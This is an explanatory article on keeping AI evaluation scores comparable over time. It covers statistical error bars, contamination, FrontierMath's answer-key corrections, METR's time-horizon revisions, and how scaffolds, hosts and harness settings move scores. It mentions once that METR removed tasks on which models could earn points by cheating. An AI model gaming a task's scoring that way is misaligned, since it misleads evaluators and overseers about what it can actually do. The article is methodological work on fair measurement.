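# Keeping AI evaluations comparable over time: versions, private and public test sets, and fair comparison across model generations

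## What must stay the same for two scores to be comparable?

An AI evaluation is a test in which a tester gives an AI system an input and applies a rule to the output to measure how well the system did. Many of the evaluations that people cite as evidence of AI progress are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. *BetterBench*, a 2024 assessment of 24 benchmarks by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, borrows a definition that also requires a community of researchers to have adopted the dataset and its metric as a shared way of comparing methods.

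If a model scored 70% last year and its successor scores 80% today, the ten-point gain is progress only if nothing else changed in the meantime, or if somebody measured how much the other changes affected the scores. Testers are still working out how to ensure this. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

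### One score taken apart

Even on a simple benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, a score depends on the model, the items, the test conditions and the scorer. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and publishes the results, chose it as an example because it has so few parts: a question, four possible answers, and a template that tells the model to respond.

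The items are the 198 questions and their answer key, and everybody uses the same ones. The model's name, however, doesn't fully identify what was tested, because testers often reach a model through a company that hosts it, and hosts differ. Epoch found that some hosts cut answers off early. One host of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS never received the correct setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so the model performed similarly at all three reasoning levels.

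The test conditions include the prompt, the time and number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) that the tester allows, and the harness, the software that runs the model on the test items and records the results. The public implementations that Epoch compared differ in whether they prompt the model to think step by step. Their default temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is, range from 0 to 1. The scorer decides whether an answer counts as correct. For GPQA Diamond, it is typically a short program that searches the response for the chosen letter; other benchmarks use a suite of software tests, a person or a second model.

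On GPQA Diamond these choices seem to matter little, since developers' own scores match those of independent testers. They matter much more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own with tools such as a web browser. An agent needs a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop that let a model act during a test, and as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, such a test measures scaffold and model together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% to 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with no change but the scaffold. (They call the scaffold a "harness", as many people do, so the word needs some care.)

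Published scores rarely come with all this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 reported results on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing. The benchmark's name can also be misleading. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" was actually its accuracy on MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. That last figure is based on a small part of the data, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one organisation. We don't know how much a second organisation's results would have differed for those pairs.

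The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions. Its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), says testers should always score every model with the same criteria and graders, but may vary prompts and settings depending on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do may have to adapt the prompt, because a prompt that suits the model badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one. "The same conditions" can therefore mean identical settings or an equal effort to bring out each model's best, and two testers who choose differently will get different gaps between the same two models.

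### Three comparisons and what each assumes

Comparing two models on the same day requires the fewest assumptions, because the tester runs both on the same items with the same harness and scorer. The tester must still assume that the settings are fair to both models, that the hosts serve both properly, and that neither has an advantage from having seen the questions before.

A fair comparison between this year's model and last year's requires the same items, answer key, harness and scorer to have been kept unchanged for a year. If the scorer is a model, its owner may have replaced it in that time. The older model's score usually comes from a record, so the tester also relies on whoever wrote it to have noted the test conditions. Rerunning the older model helps only if a host still offers it in the same form.

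A further assumption concerns contamination, the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Last year's developer and this year's developer gathered their data at different times, and the items had an extra year to spread across the web before the second one did. If contamination matters, it will therefore tend to flatter the newer model. How exposed a benchmark is depends on who can see its items:

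- A public test set consists of items that anyone can download.
- A private test set consists of items that the tester withholds from the public and from model developers. NIST announced a programme of this kind in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers submit models and NIST tests them on data that it keeps sequestered.
- A semi-private test set consists of unpublished items that the tester nevertheless sends to developers' servers whenever it tests their models. Many leading models run nowhere else.

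Estimating a growth rate across many models is the most demanding comparison. An analyst fits a trend line, a curve through the scores of successive models by release date, to estimate how fast scores are rising, in points per year or months per doubling. Every score must be comparable with the others, and the rule for which models to include must stay the same. An error that grows with release date, as contamination might, distorts the slope, while one that raises all the scores equally does not.

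A growth rate also assumes that a point is worth the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. That assumption fails at saturation, the state in which the best models score so alike, near the top of the range, that the benchmark no longer separates them. The line then flattens whatever the models are doing. For agents there is the scaffold to consider as well. Zhang and colleagues complain that people read the same number as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress and as a property of the agent somebody will deploy. In their view only the last reading is well defined, because a line of rising agent scores mixes better models with better scaffolds. (Their argument covers long tasks and models of similar ability. It has much less force for something like GPQA Diamond.)

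### Separating the models from the test

Suppose the test did change between the two scores. Call the older model m1 and the newer one m2, and let v1 and v2 be the old and new versions of the evaluation, where "version" covers everything except the model: items, conditions and scorer. Then

score(m2,v2) − score(m1,v1) = [score(m2,v2) − score(m1,v2)] + [score(m1,v2) − score(m1,v1)]

The left side is the difference between the two published scores. The first bracket is the difference between the models on the new version, which is what the reader wants to know. The second bracket is the effect of changing the test while keeping the model fixed. The two sides are equal because score(m1,v2) cancels. That score, the first model's result on the new version, is the missing number needed to separate the two effects.

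| | Old version (v1) | New version (v2) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (m1) | 70% | not run |
| Newer model (m2) | not run | 75% |

With these invented scores, the visible gain is 5 points. If m1 would have scored 60% on the new version, that version is 10 points harder for it, and the newer model is really 15 points better. If m1 would have scored 78%, the new version is easier, and the newer model is 3 points worse than m1. The two published scores are consistent with both cases. We can find out how much the change of version affected m1's score only by running m1 on both versions, not by using a larger test or analyzing the existing scores more carefully. Running older models on the new version of an evaluation is called backfilling.

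A tester could instead run m2 on the old version, v1. That also gives a difference between the models, but it may not match the difference on v2, because changing the test can affect each model differently. For example, v2 might allow twice as many tokens, which helps a model that reasons at length but not one that answers immediately. So it is not safe to measure the shift on one model and subtract it from every model's score without checking that other models shift by about as much.

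### How large a gap has to be

Even an unchanged test does not give a model the same score every time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise. The first is the choice of questions, which are a sample of all those the benchmark's makers might have written. A different sample would have been a little easier or harder for a given model. The second is the variation in the model's answers from one run to the next.

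Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the size of this noise. When a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between a model's score and the score it would get on an endless supply of similar items. For 200 items and a score near 70%, it is sqrt(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. If two such scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is sqrt(3.2² + 3.2²), or about 4.6 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 9 points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. If a newer model beats an older one by 76% to 70% on such a test, the difference may therefore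 be due to chance.

GPQA Diamond is almost exactly this size. When Epoch AI ran GPT-OSS on it with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch could not distinguish this spread from noise; repeated runs with the same setup varied about as much.

The formula can give error bars that are too narrow or too wide. They are too narrow when items are not independent, which is often the case. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several at once. On one such benchmark, DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one from the simple formula. The bars are too wide for readers who care only about these 200 items, because the choice of questions then adds no uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's statistical guidance, calls accuracy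 on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Claims about progress are nearly always about a general ability, so the wider bars that account for the choice of questions are usually right for a trend.

Comparing two models item by item is an easy way to reduce the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. Suppose that of 200 items the older model solves 140 and the newer one 152, a gap of 6 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the gap would need to exceed about 9 points to be significant. But suppose also that both models solve the same 130 items and both fail the same 38, so the newer model alone solves 22 and the older alone 10. The standard error calculated from these item-by-item differences is 2.8 points, which lowers the threshold to about 5.5 points and makes the 6-point gap significant.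 Pairing works because the same items tend to be hard for different models, and the comparison removes that shared difficulty. Wang found across many benchmarks that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one score. In the 200-item example, a paired standard error of that size would lower the threshold from 9 points to a little over 6. Averaging several answers per item lowers it further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points without pairing or averaging and at 2 to 4 points with both.

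A second drawback of changing a test is that scores from the old and new versions can't be paired, because pairing requires the same items. Wang likens the unpaired case to comparing one student's mark on this year's exam with another's on last year's. If both exams draw on the same pool of questions, the wider error bar of 9 points accounts for the chance that one exam came out easier. If the new exam draws on a harder pool, no error bar accounts for the difference, because the formula covers only random variation in which questions are drawn. Adding more items then makes the score more precise but no closer to the old scale. Backfilling addresses both problems, because running m1 and m2 on the same new items makes the first bracket of the identity a paired comparison.

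## What happens to a trend when the tasks or answer keys change?

A benchmark's owner usually has a good reason to change it. A question may have no correct answer, the answer key may be wrong, or models may have found a way to pass a task without doing it. Fixing such a fault is a comparability-breaking change, one that can alter scores even when the model stays the same.

If correcting the tasks or answer keys raises every score by the same amount, the trend line keeps its slope, but anyone who joins old scores to new ones will see a jump caused by the correction. If the correction raises strong models' scores more than weak ones', the line also gets steeper, and the growth rate depends on which version the analyst used. In 2026, Epoch AI and METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, each revised a closely watched evaluation. Their figures give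 an idea of how large the two effects can be.

### FrontierMath before and after its audit

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians, nearly all of them unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the lower three tiers as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has access to part of it. A model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer, typically a large integer or a complicated expression. A program checks the answer and awards one point or nothing, so a correct answer gets no credit if the key is wrong.

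The first version of FrontierMath, v1, had 350 problems. Epoch AI published 12 of them as examples. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it reported scores on the other 338, with 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4.

Epoch knew from the start that some problems were faulty, but it badly underestimated how many. Its original estimate was 7%. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious assumption. Then in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised a thorough human review of the flags, and on 12 June 2026 it released v2. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives these counts:

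| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |
| Private problems behind a v1 score | 290 | 48 |
| Private problems behind a v2 score | 285 | 41 |

That makes 135 corrections and 12 removals, or 42% of the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter published on release day, describes the errors as small but critical and reports that models rank similarly on v2 but all score higher. Six days later, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.4 Pro as fifth of 30 models on Tier 4, so Epoch had evidently run many existing models on the new version.

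So a reader who had used v1 to decide which of two models was better at mathematics would mostly have decided correctly, but record scores are harder to compare over time. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro held the Tier 4 record at 31%, having solved 15 of 48 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In June, on the 41 problems of v2, Doroshenko reports 58.5% (24 problems) for GPT-5.4 Pro. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. The record therefore appears to rise 57 points in five months. Part of that rise is due to better models and part to better answer keys, and the two record scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

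People do compare scores from different versions. The Decoder's article on Fable 5 compares its 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 "as recently as early 2026", without stating which version the older score comes from. Public charts can have the same problem. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), for example, plots v1 scores on Tiers 1–3. Adding v2 scores to that series without a break would make the line jump in June 2026 even if no company had released a model that month.

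### How wrong keys hold a score down

A simple model shows what to expect from a correction. Suppose a share e of the items is faulty, so that a correct solution earns no point. Suppose also that a model would solve a share p of all items if the faults were repaired, and that it is equally good at the faulty items and the sound ones. Then

old score = (1 − e) × p

gain from the correction = e × p

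If about 40% of the items are faulty, as in FrontierMath, a model that can solve 10% of the problems scores 6% and gains 4 points when the owner corrects the items. A model that can solve 50% scores 30% and gains 20 points, and one that can solve 90% scores 54% and gains 36.

The correction therefore adds the most points to the strongest models. On a percentage scale, FrontierMath's revision raises the trend line and also makes its slope, in points per year, steeper by a factor of 1/(1 − e), which is about 1.7 here. On a logarithmic scale, the revision only shifts the line up, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratios between scores unchanged.

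Under the same assumptions, no model can score above 1 − e. As models approach that ceiling, the trend line flattens, and an observer who trusts the key will mistake the plateau for a slowdown in the field or for the limit of what current models can do.

The predicted order is right for FrontierMath, since multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the ranking, and Epoch found similar rankings. A smaller correction allows a more detailed check. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grading program was wrong for one, so Epoch re-graded the models' existing answers, and GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 each gained one problem. The problem statement was wrong for the other, so Epoch re-ran every model that had scored over 10%, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the repaired problem. In total, GPT-5.2 Pro gained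 two problems out of 48, or about 4 percentage points, GPT-5 Pro gained about 2 percentage points, and most weaker models gained nothing.

The direction is as expected, but the size is not. For a model that solves about 30% of the problems, the formula gives an average gain of 0.6 problems from two corrections, and GPT-5.2 Pro gained both. Two problems are too few to say more than that. (Epoch's procedure also tilted the result slightly, because a model that had scored under 10% had no chance to gain on the second problem.)

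The maximum possible score gives a stricter test of whether faulty problems earned points. In Tiers 1–3, between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems were sound, depending on how many of the corrected problems were among the ten published examples. If faulty problems never earned a point, no v1 score could exceed 59%. For its October 2025 analysis, Epoch had pooled 127 runs of many models and found that 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved in at least one run, which is within the range for the number of sound problems.

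There are two possible explanations for this. The models of 2025 may, between them and with many attempts, have already solved nearly every sound problem. Or the old key may sometimes have awarded a point on a faulty problem, for instance when a model guessed what the author had meant or made the same mistake as the author. We can't tell which from the totals alone; we would need to know which 165 problems the models had solved. If the second explanation is right, faulty items do not always score zero, and the formula exaggerates the effect of correcting them.

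Either way, Epoch's conclusions at the time rested partly on faulty problems. It estimated that even repeated runs of all those models would solve less than 70% of the problems, allowed for errors in 10%, and concluded that the models probably couldn't solve about 20% of FrontierMath. It also cited its projection that models would score 70% in the first half of 2026. If the highest possible score on v1 was anywhere near 59%, no model could have reached 70% on that version. On v2, Fable 5 scored 87% in June.

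We can write down more generally where the formula goes wrong. Let a be the share of sound items that the model solves, b the share of faulty items on which the old key gave it a point anyway, and c the share of those items that it solves after correction. If the owner corrects every faulty item and removes none, the gain is

e × (c − b)

The simple formula assumes that b is zero and that c equals a. If the faulty problems tend to be more complicated than the sound ones, c is smaller than a and the correction adds less. There is no evidence in the error counts that harder problems were faulty more often, since Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate than the tiers below it, but comparing tiers reveals little about differences within a tier.

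Removing items can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same. If Epoch had only deleted the seven worst Tier 4 problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro had solved none of them, the model's score would have risen from 31% (15 of 48) to 37% (15 of 41).

With these reservations, the formula can give a rough idea of how much of the January-to-June rise was progress. With 38% of Tier 4 faulty, 31% on v1 corresponds to about 50% on v2, so the correction would account for 19 of the 57 points and better models for the other 38. The version hardly matters for Opus 4.5, because a score below 10% on v1 would correspond to one below about 16% on v2, still far from Fable 5's 88%. This conversion is good enough to show that mathematical ability improved in 2026, but too rough to estimate the rate of improvement.

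Run-to-run variation limits what we can conclude even from a backfilled score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs and eight different problems in total, so it solved only four both times. If a model's score changes by a problem or two after a correction, the cause may be this variation rather than the new answer keys. Re-grading stored answers, as Epoch did for the first of its January repairs, avoids this noise, but it works only when the fault is in the grading. If a problem is rewritten, the model has to attempt it again.

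### METR's revision of its time horizons

METR doesn't report a percentage of tasks solved. Its measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. If a model has a horizon of two hours, that says nothing about how long the model itself works. (Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.)

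To calculate it, METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and lets it try each one several times. For most tasks METR has paid skilled professionals to do the same work and taken the geometric mean of their successful times. For the others it uses an estimate. It then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. With b equal to 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. The human times therefore work partly like the answer key to a mathematics test. If METR changes its estimate of how long a task takes people, the models' horizons change even though their results on the tasks are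 the same.

In January 2026 METR replaced Time Horizon 1, its original version from March 2025, with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. It also updated 53 tasks, changing the definition of 27, the human time estimate of 13, and both for the other 13. The remaining 102 original tasks, which make up 45% of the new suite, did not change. METR generally removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or models could easily get the points by cheating.

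For the models it tested on both versions, METR's estimates in minutes include these:

| Model | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

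The horizon estimates for the old models went down and those for the newer ones went up, making the overall trend steeper. The pattern isn't smooth, since GPT-5's estimate rose far more than that of the stronger Opus 4.5. Between the older GPT-4 version and GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times by the old estimates and 5.9 times by the new ones, although the models and dates are the same in both calculations. With Opus 4.5 as the end point, it doubled 5.7 times by the old estimates and 6.5 times by the new ones.

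In METR's fitted trend since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days under the old version and 131 under the new one. The growth factor per year is 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days, so horizons grew by a factor of about 4.6 a year under the old version and about 6.9 under the new one. Over two years, those rates compound to factors of 21 and 48. METR describes progress under the new version as 20% more rapid, which understates the change. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but the number of doublings in a year rises by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. For the trend since 2024, the new version shortens the doubling time from 109 days to 89, which raises the yearly growth factor from 10 to about 17.

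METR points out that the new estimates and the new doubling time generally lie within the old confidence intervals. The 57% fall is an exception, as it takes that version of GPT-4 to 3.6 minutes, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. Falling within the old intervals is less reassuring than it sounds, as METR itself explains for the doubling time. The intervals describe how far an estimate might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so the estimates should have moved much less than that.

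METR also switched harnesses at the same time, from its own Vivaria software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. The new harness lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either harness. The new harness can't explain why the horizons of o3 and Opus 4.5 rose from one version to the next, since it lowered both on the old tasks. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

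METR also fitted the two trend lines to different sets of models. Its list of models that were the best of their time has 17 models in the old version and 11 in the new one. Some of the difference between 165 and 131 days could therefore come from the choice of models. The pairs in the table suggest this isn't the main cause, since the models measured in both versions are enough to produce a steeper line.

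### Why the trend since 2019 stayed the same

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had a horizon in the old version. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold, because they can't use tools the way the current one expects. Other models had been so far behind the best of their time that they were unlikely to affect the trend. METR ran o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old harness just before they became unavailable.

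METR still extended the trend back to 2019 by joining its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones for later models. The combined series has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before the revision. It looks odd that the revision made estimated growth since 2023 so much faster but left estimated growth since 2019 unchanged.

This is probably mostly because a fitted line tilts most when points near its ends move. In the series since 2023, the two GPT-4 versions are at the left end, so lowering them makes the line steeper. In the series since 2019, they are near the middle, so lowering them mainly shifts the line down. The values for the three old models at the left end of that longer series did not change because METR reused them. METR notes that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well.

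So the agreement on 196 days is much weaker confirmation than it appears, because it depends on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 having the same horizons on the new tasks as on the old ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions, the nearest models that METR did re-estimate, fell by 35% and 57%. If the horizons of the three older models had fallen about as much, the long trend would have become steeper too. Nobody knows whether they would have, and the shortest tasks, which matter most for such weak models, may have changed little.

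### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR changed its estimates again, this time to correct a statistical fault, without changing any tasks or running any models. When fitting each model's curve, METR's program had looked for the values of h and b that best matched the results after subtracting a penalty that grew with the square of b. This technique, called regularization, is often used to keep a fit from following noise. METR explained later that month that the penalty had made all the curves a little too shallow.

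A curve that is too shallow affects weak and strong models in opposite ways. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so the data determine its curve mainly where success is high. From there, a shallow curve falls too slowly as tasks get longer, and it crosses 50% at a task length that is too long. A weak model fails most tasks, so the data determine its curve where success is low. Followed from there towards shorter tasks, a shallow curve rises too slowly and reaches 50% at a task length that is too short. The mistake therefore lowered the weak models' horizons and raised those of the strong ones, as the new tasks had done in January.

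Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The January figures all predate the correction, so the growth factor of 6.9 a year is probably somewhat too high.

The same analysis found that better results on short tasks can shorten a model's time horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and each such failure makes the fitted curve shallower. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A faulty scorer that rejected correct solutions to short tasks could therefore lengthen a strong model's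 time horizon, the opposite of what wrong answer keys did in FrontierMath.

The choice of tasks also matters a great deal for the models with the longest horizons. Leaving out the roughly 15% of METR's tasks that are public changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's estimate.

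### Was the new task suite worth the break?

METR argues that the old suite had become too easy to measure the best models. Only 14 of its tasks took people eight hours or longer, while the new suite has 31 such tasks. For Opus 4.5, the old version gave a horizon of 289 minutes with an upper bound 4.4 times as high, and the new version reduces that ratio to 2.3. Keeping the old tasks would have preserved comparability with past results, but the measurements would have become less informative with each new model, and the suite would still have included tasks that METR knew to be faulty. METR concludes that the new suite is an improvement and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

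This is a strong case, but the gain in precision is smaller than the narrower intervals suggest. The number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number METR had timed people on fell from six to five. For the other 26, METR relies on estimates, and according to its later analysis, one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. The confidence intervals do not account for this error. Correcting for it might lower the horizons of the best models by around 30%, although METR considers anything from no reduction to 60% possible. In a METR publication, a main author of the original time-horizon paper also relays a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

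METR acknowledges a more basic weakness. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend, which it calls a natural consequence of changing the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". The added tasks came from the same collection as many of the old ones, and METR included them once they had passed its quality checks. This is a sensible way to find usable tasks, but it doesn't draw them at random from a defined population of work, so there is no fact about which of the two growth rates is right for "software tasks" in general. The researcher who passed on the warning makes the related point that benchmark developers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two.

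The same researcher argues that readers should care about the slope of the long-run trend, not the exact horizon of any one model, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude and errors of a factor of two hardly matter at that scale. This is convincing for the trend from 2019 to 2025, but less so for the short recent periods that people use to judge whether progress is speeding up. Estimated growth since 2023 is a factor of 4.6 a year in one version and 6.9 in the other, and anyone quoting either figure should name the version. Since May 2026, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, so it will have to change the suite again.

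## How much do test conditions and scoring rules move a score?

A model's score can change even when the tasks and answer key stay the same, because it also depends on how evaluators run the model and what they count as a success. For agents, these choices can affect scores more than moving from one generation of models to the next.

### Prompts, scaffolds and hosts

Test conditions affect GPQA Diamond scores relatively little. Most testers don't use the code released with the benchmark but write their own version for a larger library of benchmarks. Epoch AI compared four such libraries. One of them, OpenAI's simple-evals, gives Claude 3 Opus a long system prompt (general instructions that precede the question), GPT-4.1 a one-line prompt and reasoning models none. Still, Epoch couldn't distinguish the effect of such differences on GPT-OSS's scores from noise.

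The choice of scaffold has a much larger effect. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues, mostly bugs, from open-source Python projects, and an agent resolves an issue if its code change passes a set of software tests. Epoch found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. In older examples from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. Claude 3.7's lead over GPT-4o therefore ranges from 29 to 47 points, depending on which scores are compared.

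Part of the reason is that an agent has to call its tools in the format the scaffold expects, and developers train their models for some formats more than others. In Epoch's early runs, some models often failed to call the tools at all, so they failed the task whether or not they could have fixed the bug. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with Agentless.

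A tester can guard against the worst of this by first reproducing a known score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety checked its setup by reproducing the GPT-5.4 scores that OpenAI had reported with its own coding agent. This check can catch a broken setup, but it can't show that the setup suits other developers' models equally well.

The company that hosts the model can matter even more. Epoch ran GLM-4.6, an open model, on GPQA Diamond through 15 hosts. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the model scored around 80% through the best hosts and below 40% through the worst. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so the spread partly reflects hosts that returned no answer. For its published scores, Epoch retries until no errors remain,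 but this doesn't help if a host always cuts long answers short. The interface used to reach the model also matters. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user.

These faults tend to affect new models more. Epoch found that hosts served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and it expects such bugs to disappear over time. Since testers want to score a new model in its first days, the errors mostly lower the latest point on a trend line. Testing the model again a few months later would correct this.

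### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

In 2026 two organisations argued publicly about how much of a score was due to the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal, how the game works and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize's tests showed that people can solve every game, but because the score depends on efficiency, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

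ARC Prize initially gave every model the same system prompt and a deliberately plain harness (the software around the model), because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the harness's developers. It had evidence that a harness can make scores misleading. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

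On the official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI responded on 29 July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which argued that the harness had made the model forget what it was doing, in two ways.

OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action, and the official harness discarded it after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Retaining the reasoning in the conversation lets the model build on it.

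The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its record of its early moves. With compaction, the system instead summarizes the conversation when it gets too long and continues from the summary. The model loses detail but keeps what it has learned about the game.

With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games roughly tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used only a sixth of the output tokens. The 7.8% comes from different, unpublished games, so comparing it with the 38.3% would overstate the gain as about fivefold. OpenAI's 38.3% also doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5, because the two models played different games and nobody had chosen settings for Opus 5 in the same way.

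OpenAI's case rests on how it trains and runs its models, not on whether they beat Opus 5. The company trains them to keep their reasoning, runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, and offers both settings to API users. A test that turns both settings off measures a configuration that OpenAI advises its customers against.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general-purpose settings available to all users of the interface. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

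Five weeks later ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results on the day of its launch. Its Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward notes that they choose to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the unpublished games, for six settings of how much the model reasons:

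| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
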